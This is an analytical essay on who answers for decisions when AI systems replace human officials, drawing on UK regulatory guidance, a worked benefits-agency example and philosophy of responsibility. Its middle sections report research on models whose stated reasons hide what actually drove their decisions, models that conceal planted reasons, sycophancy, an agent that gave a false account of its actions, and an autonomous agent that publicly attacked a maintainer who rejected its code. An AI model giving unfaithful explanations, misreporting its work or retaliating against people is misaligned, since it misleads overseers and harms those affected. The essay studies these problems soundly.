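# Who answers when AI makes decisions that people used to make

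## What changes when a machine takes over a human decision?

Public bodies and companies use computer systems to decide who receives a disability benefit, who gets a loan and whom an employer invites to interview, decisions that officials and managers used to make. The decision has the same effect as before, but there may be no one who weighed the case and could explain it. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, described this problem in joint guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. Its chapter *The principles to follow*, which asks organisations to reflect on a system's impacts, states that AI systems increasingly serve as "trustees of human decision-making", yet individuals "cannot hold these systems directly accountable" for the consequences.

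A trustee uses a power for someone else's benefit and must explain to them how she has used it. An AI system can take over the first part of that role, since its output may determine what happens to a person, but the explanation goes missing. The ICO's *Definitions* says that when a human makes a decision, the individual knows whom to ask for an explanation, whereas with an AI system the responsibility "can be less clear". The ICO added that there should be "no loss of accountability" when organisations move from human decisions to AI ones, but it remains an open question whether they can meet that requirement.

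The guidance is under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act changed the law in June 2025. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as the culture department announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. In decision support, a system gives a score or recommendation and a person decides. If a benefits agency's software refuses a claim and sends the letter, the refusal is an automated decision. If the software marks the claim "probably ineligible" and an officer reads the file and makes up her own mind, the agency is using decision support. The software's output may be identical in both cases, but the cases differ in what happens between that output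 and the letter.

UK law makes nearly the same distinction. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to automated decision-making (ADM) under the country's main data protection law, special rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved. The rules cover a system that evaluates whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. They may also cover quite simple software, since the definition does not require AI. They do not cover a shop terminal that rejects a type of payment card, because a person chose in advance which cards to accept and the terminal only applies that choice.

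The standard depends mostly on whether human involvement is "meaningful", which means that a reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and uses them. The ICO wants a person to review every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The work of the system's designers doesn't count either, because they finished it long before any particular claimant applied. A personnel manager who looks through the clocking-in data and then decides to issue a warning for lateness does meet the standard, even though a machine flagged the case.

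### Responsibility, answerability, accountability and liability

When people ask who is responsible for a wrong decision, they may want several things, and an organisation can often provide one while withholding the rest.

Moral responsibility for an outcome means that one can fairly be praised or blamed for it, or required to give reasons for it. For example, an officer who carelessly loses a claimant's medical report and then refuses the claim for lack of evidence is to blame for the refusal.

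Someone is answerable for a decision if others can demand her reasons and judge them. Suppose the officer refused the claim because the report describes the claimant walking 200 metres unaided. The officer can give that reason, and the claimant can reply that the report is older than her last operation. This exchange is worth having even if nobody behaved badly.

Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain a decision to others who can question it and impose consequences. The head of the agency is accountable to a parliamentary committee if the committee can summon her, question her about wrongful refusals and press for her removal. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, defines the relation as one in which an agent must justify its conduct to a forum that supervises, asks questions and passes judgement. It adds three necessary conditions.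 Both sides must recognise the forum's authority, the agent must be open to outside questioning, and the scrutiny must limit how the agent uses its power.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right, and it may exist without moral fault. An employer may have to pay when its delivery driver hits a parked car, even if the employer chose and trained the driver carefully.

Answerability and accountability are the closest pair. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, by Williams, Cloete and colleagues, compares the many existing taxonomies of accountability and finds a sense of answerability at the core of each. Accountability also needs a forum. An officer may have excellent reasons and be willing to give them, but she isn't accountable to a claimant who can't make her give them and has no tribunal to take them to. Who sits in the forum matters too. *The Concept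 of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) repeats an observation by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A benefits agency could easily end up in the same position, reporting fully to its minister while telling the claimant nothing.

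Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be accountable for something without being morally responsible for it. Lechterman reports one prominent view that she cannot, because it would be unfair to demand an account from someone who bears no responsibility. Others, including Helen Nissenbaum in her early work on computing, hold that people can rightly be held accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done. The second view fits institutions better. Novelli and colleagues point to strict liability, where the law calls someone to account whether or not she was at fault. They also note that a person can be responsible for something and have nobody in particular to answer to.

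This is why a responsibility gap can occur without an accountability gap, and vice versa. A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for a responsible person but nobody can fairly be held responsible. An accountability gap occurs when nobody can be made to explain a decision and face consequences, whether or not somebody is responsible.

A system might wrongly refuse claims because of a fault that no reasonable test would have caught. If the law names the agency's director as the person who must explain the system's decisions, and a tribunal can order her to reopen them, the claimants get an explanation and their money, even though perhaps no one is to blame. Alternatively, a manager might have bought the system knowing that it had failed its tests, and the agency might never tell claimants that a system is deciding. The manager is then plainly to blame, but nobody is in a position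 to question her. On Lechterman's analysis, an accountability gap opens when the parties do not agree on who owes an account to whom and by what standard, or when those who owe one systematically fail to give it. A legislature can act on both problems, but it can't make the director blameworthy for a fault that nobody could have foreseen.

### A hundred officers and one system

A hypothetical agency shows what automation changes even when it makes no more mistakes than people did. The agency decides 50,000 disability-support claims a year. At first, a hundred officers decide 500 claims each and get 4% of them wrong, which is 20 wrong decisions per officer and 2,000 in all. The agency then replaces the officers with a single system that also gets 4% of the claims wrong, so there are still 2,000 wrong decisions and comparing error rates would show no difference.

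The officers' errors and the system's errors differ first in who can give reasons for them. For each of the officers' 2,000 errors, a person read the file and came to a view. She may have forgotten the case or left the agency, or she may give neater reasons than she had at the time, but a claimant or a supervisor had someone to ask. When the system decides, the director can explain why the agency bought it, the developer can explain how its engineers trained it, and a technician can print out the data and the score, but none of them considered this claimant's case.

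The errors may also fall on different people. Suppose 2,500 of the claimants, one in twenty, have conditions that vary from day to day, as multiple sclerosis often does, and the system relies on a form that records only what a claimant could do on the day of the assessment. If the system wrongly decides 2,000 of these claims and gets every other claim right, its overall error rate is still 4%. The officers would have got about 100 of these claims wrong if their mistakes were unrelated to the type of condition. For a claimant with a variable condition, the risk of a wrong decision has therefore risen from one in twenty-five to four in five.

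| | A hundred officers | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in a year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions among 2,500 claimants with variable conditions | about 100 | 2,000 |
| Errors that remain after a second, independent officer looks, or after a second run of the system | about 80 | 2,000 |

The numbers are extreme to make the mechanism clear. Officers can share a prejudice that makes their errors cluster too, and a system's errors might be scattered. The agency can find out which pattern it has only by breaking down the errors by type of claimant. Still, replacing a hundred officers with a single system replaces a hundred somewhat different readings of the rules with one.

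The same point decides what a second opinion is worth. If a second officer makes mistakes independently of the first, she will repeat the error in 4% of the 2,000 wrongly decided claims, which is 80, and put the other 1,920 right. Real officers are not independent, since they learn from the same manual and a hard case is hard for everybody. Even if the second officer repeated half of the errors, though, 1,000 claimants would get the right result by asking again. A system that always gives the same output for the same file will repeat all 2,000. (Some AI systems do vary from run to run, but chance variation is not a fresh look at the evidence.)

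Automation also spreads mistakes faster. An officer who decides 500 claims a year, about two each working day, can get a few dozen wrong by misunderstanding a new rule before a colleague notices, and at worst all 500. If the same mistake is built into a system, it affects every claim from the start, and if the system clears the year's claims overnight, all the wrong letters go out before anyone can complain. Williams and colleagues list this among the known dangers of automated decisions, which "scale" whatever flaws the process already had. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives out-of-date data as an example of an error that can spread this way, and warns that people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. A disability support agency therefore can't count on complaints to reveal a fault early.

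Uniformity also has benefits. The ICO notes that the outcome depends less on which officer opens the file, and that an organisation can audit and improve the criteria. An agency that discovers the fault in its form can correct it once, run the claims again and find most of the people it wronged. If a hundred officers had made the decisions, it would have to reopen files one at a time to look for mistakes with no common cause. The correction still depends on someone asking why the claims were refused and someone else having to answer.

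### How common automated decisions are

Few businesses in the United Kingdom report making automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, puts the share in 2024 at 1% of businesses that handle digitised data, and 10% of those with 250 or more employees. Businesses that handle digitised data were 77% of the total. The figures come from a government survey, the *UK Business Data Survey 2024* (2024).

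Its successor, the *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), reports that 5% of businesses using AI made automated decisions, rising to 8% among large businesses using AI. Since 41% of data-handling businesses used AI, this is about 2% of all data-handling businesses. The surveyors changed the question's wording and this time asked only businesses that said they used AI, which excluded firms whose software applies a scoring formula without AI. The change in results therefore doesn't show that automated decision-making doubled.

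The ICO reports that in 2024, 75% of UK financial firms used AI and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, based on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous, and firms classed 62% as "low materiality", a description that would not fit automated credit scoring. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, the 55% covers applications with "some degree of" automated decision-making. That is a much looser test than the absence of meaningful human involvement, and this difference in definition explains most of the gap between 55% and 2%.

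There is no comparable percentage for public bodies. Central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. By November 2025 the register listed more than 100 tools, including some for detecting welfare fraud and for scoring the risk in claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Some of these tools make decisions, while others only advise. A single tool can also reach far more people than a typical firm's software, so the number of organisations or tools is a poor guide to how many people are affected.

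Public concern is much more widespread than reported use. The ICO cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults expressed concern that computers will increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. The figure doesn't measure how strong their concern is.

The reported numbers are so low partly because of what organisations call their systems. According to the ICO, many classify a system as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support", and the ICO infers that automated decisions are rare because people stay involved, not because automation is rare. That is probably right for many systems. But the label depends on an organisation's own view of its reviewers, and the 2024 survey asked about decisions made "without any human involvement", whereas the legal test is whether that involvement is meaningful. A firm whose staff approve every output without scrutiny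 could truthfully answer that it makes no automated decisions. Among businesses that have adopted AI, 84% say they check its outputs and 67% say they check them significantly, which suggests that roughly one in six checks only lightly. On recruitment, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's conclusion that the law requires "a greater range of safeguards" than employers appeared to have in place.

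The invented agency could drop out of the statistics on automated decisions by hiring only five clerks. Each would confirm 10,000 of the system's outputs a year, about forty a day, without opening a file. The agency could then describe the system as decision support and tell the next survey that a person is involved in every claim. The same 2,000 claimants would get the wrong decision, and all 50,000 decisions would still count as automated under the ICO's tests.

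## Can an AI system answer for its decisions?

When clerks confirm a system's refusals without opening the files, nobody at the agency has reasons of their own for refusing a particular claim. But many current AI systems can write reasons for what they produce, so the agency might invite the claimant to question the system. Whether that would restore what she has lost depends on what it takes to answer for a decision.

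### What answering requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, calling someone morally responsible means crediting her with certain powers and capacities and seeing her behaviour as the result of using them. Philosophers disagree about which powers and capacities these are. David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a full theory must distinguish three conceptions of responsibility. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability evaluates a person's character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for other people.

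A benefits officer can be responsible in all three ways. If she refuses claims because she distrusts anyone who looks well, her distrust reflects on her character. If a claimant asks why she relied on a medical report written before his operation, he is asking about her judgement. If he resents her for not bothering to read his file, he is objecting to her lack of regard for him. Accountability in Shoemaker's sense is narrower than the institutional relation between an official and a forum, since someone may deserve resentment even when no tribunal is involved. Shoemaker developed the division partly for people who are capable of one kind of responsibility but not another.

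Angela Smith replied to Shoemaker in a 2012 paper with the same main title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defending a unified account of responsibility. In *Deep Responsibility*, she holds that a person is responsible for something if it makes sense to ask her to justify it. On Smith's view, a machine that cannot answer is not responsible in any deep sense, while on Shoemaker's it might still be responsible in one of the other two senses, attributability or accountability.

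*Answerability Without Answers* (2014) explains that, in this debate, to answer means to give reasons that at least purport to justify what one did. Satisfying the claimant takes somewhat more. The officer has to understand that the claimant is asking about this refusal, not about how the form works. She has to give her actual reasons for the decision, and she has to accept judgement on them, reopening the decision if there is a good objection. Finally, some consequence has to matter to her, such as a reprimand or the embarrassment of having been careless. The first three conditions belong to answerability and the last to accountability.

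An AI system does best on attributability. If it wrongly refuses nearly everyone with a variable condition, the refusals come from a stable tendency in the system, not from chance or the clerk who posted the letters. But character also involves what someone cares about. An officer who distrusts people who look well is uncharitable, whereas the system's fault may only be that its form had no place to record bad days.

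AI systems vary in how well they handle a claimant's demand for an answer. A scoring formula returns the same number whatever she asks, but a language model can distinguish a question about the rules from one about her case and answer the one she asked. Philosophers dispute whether this is understanding, but the claimant could reasonably set that dispute aside if the other conditions were met.

### Giving a justification and reporting a cause

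The case for letting an AI system answer for its decisions is stronger than it was a few years ago. A language model that has refused a claim can cite the rule, quote the medical report and withdraw the refusal if the claimant mentions a relevant operation, and it might do this better than a tired officer would.

The reason a model gives for a decision may justify it without having caused it. Suppose a model refuses a claim on the grounds that the claimant can walk 200 metres. If someone deletes that line from the file and the model then approves the claim, the line affected the decision. If the model still refuses, but approves the claim when someone changes the claimant's name, the 200 metres may have been a justification for a decision that had another cause.

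In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models, most of them released in 2025, on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They created pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, counted how often the decision changed, and checked whether the model's written reasoning cited the attribute. In one loan pair that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected the other. In its reasoning, the model never cited religion, and it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval.

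Over 2,500 loan applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. In hiring, the unstated effects were mostly between three and five points, in favour of women and of applicants whose résumés identified them as Black. These shifts are small, the loan applications were synthetic, and newer models may behave differently. But if 10,000 of the invented agency's claimants mentioned a minority religion, a shift of 3.7 points would mean about 370 more approvals than if they had not, and few of the letters would give religion as a reason.

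Models do not always acknowledge such an influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning trace, the working they write before they respond, in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. The rate was lower for hints that appealed to an expert's opinion (53.9%) or to an answer the model had supposedly given earlier (35.5%).

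These rates depend on who judges, and a second classification method put the overall figure at 82.6%. The difference between the reasoning traces and the final answers matters more to a claimant, who normally receives the answer. A rough keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers, and the gap appeared in all twelve models.

Asking the model may not help. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a reason in the reasoning traces of three models, confirmed that it changed their answers, and asked the models why their answers had changed. The models mostly gave unrelated reasons, and they concealed the planted reason more often when it was ugly. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its own agents had given a false account of what it had done.

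There is good evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Other models made the predictions, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

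gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, it has gained 4 of the 20 points available, which is a gain of 20%. The models' explanations produced gains of between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had reached the same answer, even when those models were stronger. So stated reasons carry information about how a model decides.

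Still, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A claimant who received an explanation like that could not tell it from a sound one, because she sees only her own case.

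Researchers also disagree about where the useful information comes from. Mayne and colleagues take their result as a sign that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to explain itself generally does so better than a different model trained to explain it. But in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour and each other's.

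Even a correct self-report may come from something simpler than self-monitoring. In some experiments, models have seemed to detect when researchers tampered with their internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated the test on four models and added a condition with an unusual prompt but no tampering. The models often reported tampering anyway, which suggests that they were responding to something odd and not to their internal states. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have special access to those states as mixed. If a system has no such access, its account of itself is an informed guess that an auditor could make equally well, and a claimant gains little by asking the system.

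### People also misreport their reasons

One reply is that people are no better at explaining their own decisions. In experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people explain a remark by giving considerations that make sense of it, not by reporting the activity of their neurons, and that a language model can do the same.

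This reply is right that the claimant doesn't need to know the mechanism behind a decision. A printout of the model's internal numbers would be no more use to her than a brain scan of the officer. The reply is also right that an officer may be mistaken about why she refused a claim. Nobody could answer for a decision if doing so required perfect self-knowledge.

But an officer who gives a reason also commits herself to it. If she says that the 200 metres decided the matter and the claimant shows that the report is out of date, she has to reopen the case or find a better reason. Her supervisor can expect her to check the date of the next report. When a language model concedes the same point, its concession doesn't affect the next claimant unless someone retrains the model or stores the exchange where the system will use it. The difference is smaller for systems that keep a memory from one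 case to the next, though someone still has to decide which concessions they should keep.

A change of answer also does not show that the model has weighed the objection. Young cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested. If a system gives way to bad objections as readily as to good ones, persistent claimants will fare better than diffident ones. An officer can have the same weakness, but her supervisor can discuss it with her.

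The system is easier to investigate than the officer in one respect, because investigators can remove a line from a file and have the system decide again with no memory of its first decision. Karvonen and colleagues ran many tests of this kind. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a simple random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the function's inputs had neutral names instead of "max" and "min". A full investigation cost about one or two dollars. The agency could therefore learn what drives its system's refusals with some confidence, perhaps more than it ever had about its officers. But the system is only the evidence in such an inquiry, and someone must still choose the tests and decide whether the cause they reveal was a good reason to refuse a disabled person support.

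### Accepting judgement and bearing a consequence

Early in 2026, a software agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system for autonomous agents, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. A maintainer rejected it, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues report in *No One to Blame* (2026) that the agent later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. They take this as a sign that it could not learn from consequences. This is weak evidence, because the offence was the attack, not the code submissions. But the case does show that an apology is worth little when nobody knows whether it commits the agent to anything.

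The agency could respond to a bad decision by correcting its system, restricting it or switching it off, any of which may prevent the next error. A sanction in the ordinary sense also takes away something the wrongdoer wants to keep, and she can recognise the loss as a response to what she did. Whether any AI system has interests of its own is an open question, but the benefits system has no salary, career or reputation to lose, as its director does.

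Nguyen and colleagues asked more generally when no amount of effort can make anyone accountable for an AI system. They analysed 15 academic papers and then 27 interviews they had conducted with AI professionals for a wider project on accountability. Thirteen of the interviewees had a technical background, seven a legal one and seven a mixed social and technical one, with six years' experience on average. The researchers sorted their findings into nine categories and 20 themes. Some are familiar organisational problems, such as responsibility spread across suppliers, commercial secrecy, or a person who is formally in charge but has no authority to intervene. Others concern the AI system itself, which cannot go to prison and, in the researchers' view, cannot take a punishment to heart.

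Two of the themes came only from the interviews. In twenty passages, interviewees described people who build or run AI systems without knowing the standards that apply to them. In eight, they asserted that nobody can sanction an AI system. One engineering manager said, "We cannot put an algorithm to jail". The academic papers focused more on the opacity of the systems and on the stories organisations tell to excuse themselves. The researchers turned the themes into 20 diagnostic questions, applied them to OpenClaw using three public sources, and found 17 of the 20 conditions.

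The numbers are limited evidence because they count passages rather than people, and the original interview questions were not written for this purpose. The researchers also acknowledge that OpenClaw was an extreme case to choose. Most importantly, the interviews record what professionals believe about AI systems, and even a widespread belief that machines can't accept judgement doesn't show whether they can.

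The study is also less pessimistic than its title. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale. An organisation can fix the problems at one end with existing measures, such as making clear which employee answers for which decision. Most of the others would need new rules or different incentives. They consider a problem unfixable only at the far end, where every candidate lacks the capacities that accountability requires. Their main example is an AI system asked to answer for itself.

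### The comparison with companies

A company can't be imprisoned and has no feelings, yet courts fine it, regulators question it and customers blame it. The philosopher Christian List compared companies with AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). If a company can be accountable, lacking a human mind doesn't seem to disqualify an AI system.

A company's decisions can also be its own in a fairly strong sense, because a group's procedure can produce a decision that most of its members would have rejected. Suppose a three-member panel must decide a claim that succeeds only if the claimant's condition is both lasting and severe. The first member thinks it is both, the second thinks it is lasting but not severe, and the third thinks it is severe but not lasting. If the panel votes on each point separately, it finds by two to one that the condition is lasting and by two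 to one that it is severe. It therefore approves the claim, even though two of the three members would have refused it.

The comparison therefore refutes one simple argument against machines, that only an individual with a mind of her own can be party to an accountability relationship. It also supports the point that accountability is partly a status that institutions confer. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with being a company director, which nobody becomes through expertise alone. A legislature could give an AI system a registered name, a bank account and the capacity to be sued.

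The comparison fails because a company meets the conditions of answering through the people in it. When a tribunal asks why the company refused a claim, a manager reads the question, finds the file and talks to the colleagues who handled it. The company's lawyers contest the objection or concede it, and the board changes the policy. A fine reduces what the shareholders receive and may lead to a director losing her job, which gives them a reason to prevent the next mistake. Even the members of the panel, two of whom disagreed with its decision, can explain how they voted and take responsibility for the procedure.

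If all those people left and only the registered name and bank account remained, the tribunal could seize the money but would have nobody to question. An AI system with legal status but no people behind it would be in that position from the start. It might generate replies to the tribunal's questions, but they would have all the weaknesses of the stated reasons described above.

A company's statements can also be unreliable, since its press office may give a justification that played no part in the decision. In that case, a tribunal can summon the people who were at the meeting where it was decided and compare their accounts with the minutes. A tribunal can test an AI system in other ways, but it cannot call a witness who took part in the system's decision.

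### Giving AI systems duties of their own

Some researchers think the law should give certain AI systems duties whether or not the systems could ever answer for themselves in the full sense. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. They argue that a society can grant some of these without the others. For example, it could make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

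Their main precedent is maritime law. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner is abroad and hidden behind several shell companies, so courts allow a claimant to sue the ship. If nobody comes to court to defend it, the court can sell the vessel or its cargo to pay the claim. The procedure does not require the ship to understand anything. Leibo and colleagues have in mind an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps operating after its owner has died or when nobody can identify the owner. If it harms someone, a court could seize its funds or withdraw its registration.

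Sanctions work only if the agent remains identifiable. A person can't easily change her face and relationships to escape a penalty, but a sanctioned agent might copy itself and return under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens as a new firm. They propose registers, permanent identifiers and financial stakes that the agent forfeits, and they want the companies that supply the underlying models to refuse service to agents without valid credentials. Leibo and colleagues also suggest that the threat of a fine could deter an agent that owns property, though this would depend on how its designers had made it respond to losses. Sanctions would give the public a means of control, but they wouldn't help the claimant find out why she was refused.

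If an AI system has an owner, the proposal could make things worse by shielding the people behind the system. Leibo and colleagues draw on the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business, which capped the owner's liability. They suggest a digital version, in which an AI agent would have to hold capital or insurance to cover damage it might do. Suppose the invented agency registers its system as a legal person with a fund of £1 million, and the system wrongly refuses 2,000 claims worth £5,000 each. The claimants have lost £10 million. If liability is limited to the fund, they receive £500 each on average, and the agency that chose the system and saved on salaries owes them nothing more.

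Compensation needn't be limited to what the fund holds. A law could require enough capital to cover the likely harm, or leave the owner liable for the rest. Leibo and colleagues also allow for pursuing the operator where one can be found. The fund is then a form of compulsory insurance, which may be a very good idea but no longer depends on the AI system being a person. Their best argument concerns systems without an identifiable owner, but a public agency's benefits system has one.

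An AI system can also shield people less formally. In the OpenClaw incident, the agent appeared under a human-seeming identity, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. The maintainer it had attacked estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. People argued about the agent's grievance while its operator stayed anonymous. An agency that told claimants to take up their refused claims with "the system" could benefit in the same way without any change in the law.

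Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, opposes making the AI system itself a criminal defendant. He considers agents that hire people through online labour platforms to carry out parts of a crime, perhaps without the workers knowing it. Such an agent has no legal personhood and no guilty mind, and he finds holding it responsible unsatisfying on practical grounds. He would instead extend the liability of users, hired workers and developers, in some cases without proof of intent. Nguyen and colleagues likewise conclude that where an AI system lacks the capacities accountability requires, regulators can only move the burden to people, regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use. Liability without fault would compensate claimants, but it would not settle whether anyone deserves blame, and some philosophers argue that no person does for certain decisions by learning systems.

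## Why might no person be responsible for what an AI system decides?

### Machines that keep learning

The best-known argument for this view predates today's AI systems. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias considered machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what to expect, and by using the machine she accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

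Matthias thought that a learning machine could leave both of them blameless. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it, and nobody in the building chose the new ones. The argument runs as follows:

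1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case once it has adapted to its surroundings.
3. The machine's operators can't do so either.
4. Nobody else is a candidate, since the machine can't answer for itself.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

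Matthias supports the second premise with a short history of programming. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct any mistake. The trainer of a neural network gives it examples, and the network stores what it learns as a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use, so their makers have to allow them to make mistakes.

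Society can then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Matthias considers giving them up unrealistic because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs. Having a person check every output often removes the reason for using the machine. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, designed for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist could check each diagnosis, the clinic wouldn't need the system. The invented benefits agency has an easier choice because it had a hundred officers who could do the work.

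The second premise also fits some systems better than others. If the agency's system gives the same output for the same file every time, the agency can run it on old claims to find out how it treats people with variable conditions. But suppose the system retrains itself every week and counts a refusal as correct if nobody appeals. Claimants with variable conditions are often too ill to appeal, so the system starts to refuse more of their claims. By the spring it refuses claims it would have approved when the developer delivered it, although neither the developer nor the agency's director decided that it should.

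Even then, the director might have known that something like this could happen. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts perform badly, but he replies that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. This is the weakest point in his argument. The director couldn't have predicted that one particular claimant would be refused, but she may not have needed to. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), holds that an executive can't plead ignorance if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By Thompson's standard, the director escapes responsibility only if the whole pattern of refusals was unforeseeable, which is much rarer.

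Matthias extends the argument to legal liability, but it doesn't carry over, because liability can exist without fault.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion by ruling out the candidates one by one. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

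The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army took the risk. More importantly, an aircraft that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

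The next candidate is the officer who sent the aircraft. Armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts the same practice for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. He thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair when a weapon really selects its own targets, because the officer's order no longer determines whom it attacks.

Sparrow argues that the aircraft can't be held responsible either, because punishing it would mean making it suffer in a way that could move us to pity. If a machine could suffer like that, we would have to mourn its destruction as we mourn a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commander doesn't control them but don't understand enough to deserve punishment.

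Sparrow draws a stronger moral conclusion than Matthias. He believes we owe it even to our enemies that someone can answer for their deaths. Using such a weapon is therefore unfair to its victims if nobody takes the blame, or to the officer if she is blamed for something she didn't control.

By Sparrow's reasoning, the director of the benefits agency remains responsible for using its system, because a system that applies one fixed pattern to every form is more like the artillery shell than the imagined aircraft. The same elimination could be tried at the agency, since the developer warned that the system was unreliable for variable conditions, the director never chose to refuse any of these claimants, and nobody can punish the system. But Sparrow's argument applies only if the system makes choices in a much stronger sense than following a fixed pattern.

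### Many hands

Sparrow asks whether each candidate alone could bear the whole blame. In large organisations, though, a harm may come from many people who each did a little. Thompson described this in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) as the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where teams of designers, engineers and programmers build most systems.

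Suppose an analyst at the agency copies an old form that has no space to describe bad days. The developer's engineers train the system on the completed forms, as their contract requires. A purchasing officer accepts a test report that gives only the overall error rate, and a manager shortens the trial period to meet the minister's deadline. The system then wrongly refuses 2,000 people. Each decision was a small mistake at worst, and most would have been harmless without the others.

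The same problem could arise without a learning machine. If the agency had given its clerks a printed table of points to add up from the same form, they would have refused the same people. Somebody at the agency knew each of the relevant facts, but nobody put them together. An agency can address this by making one person responsible for collecting them. Matthias describes a different cause, which is that nobody could have known the relevant facts.

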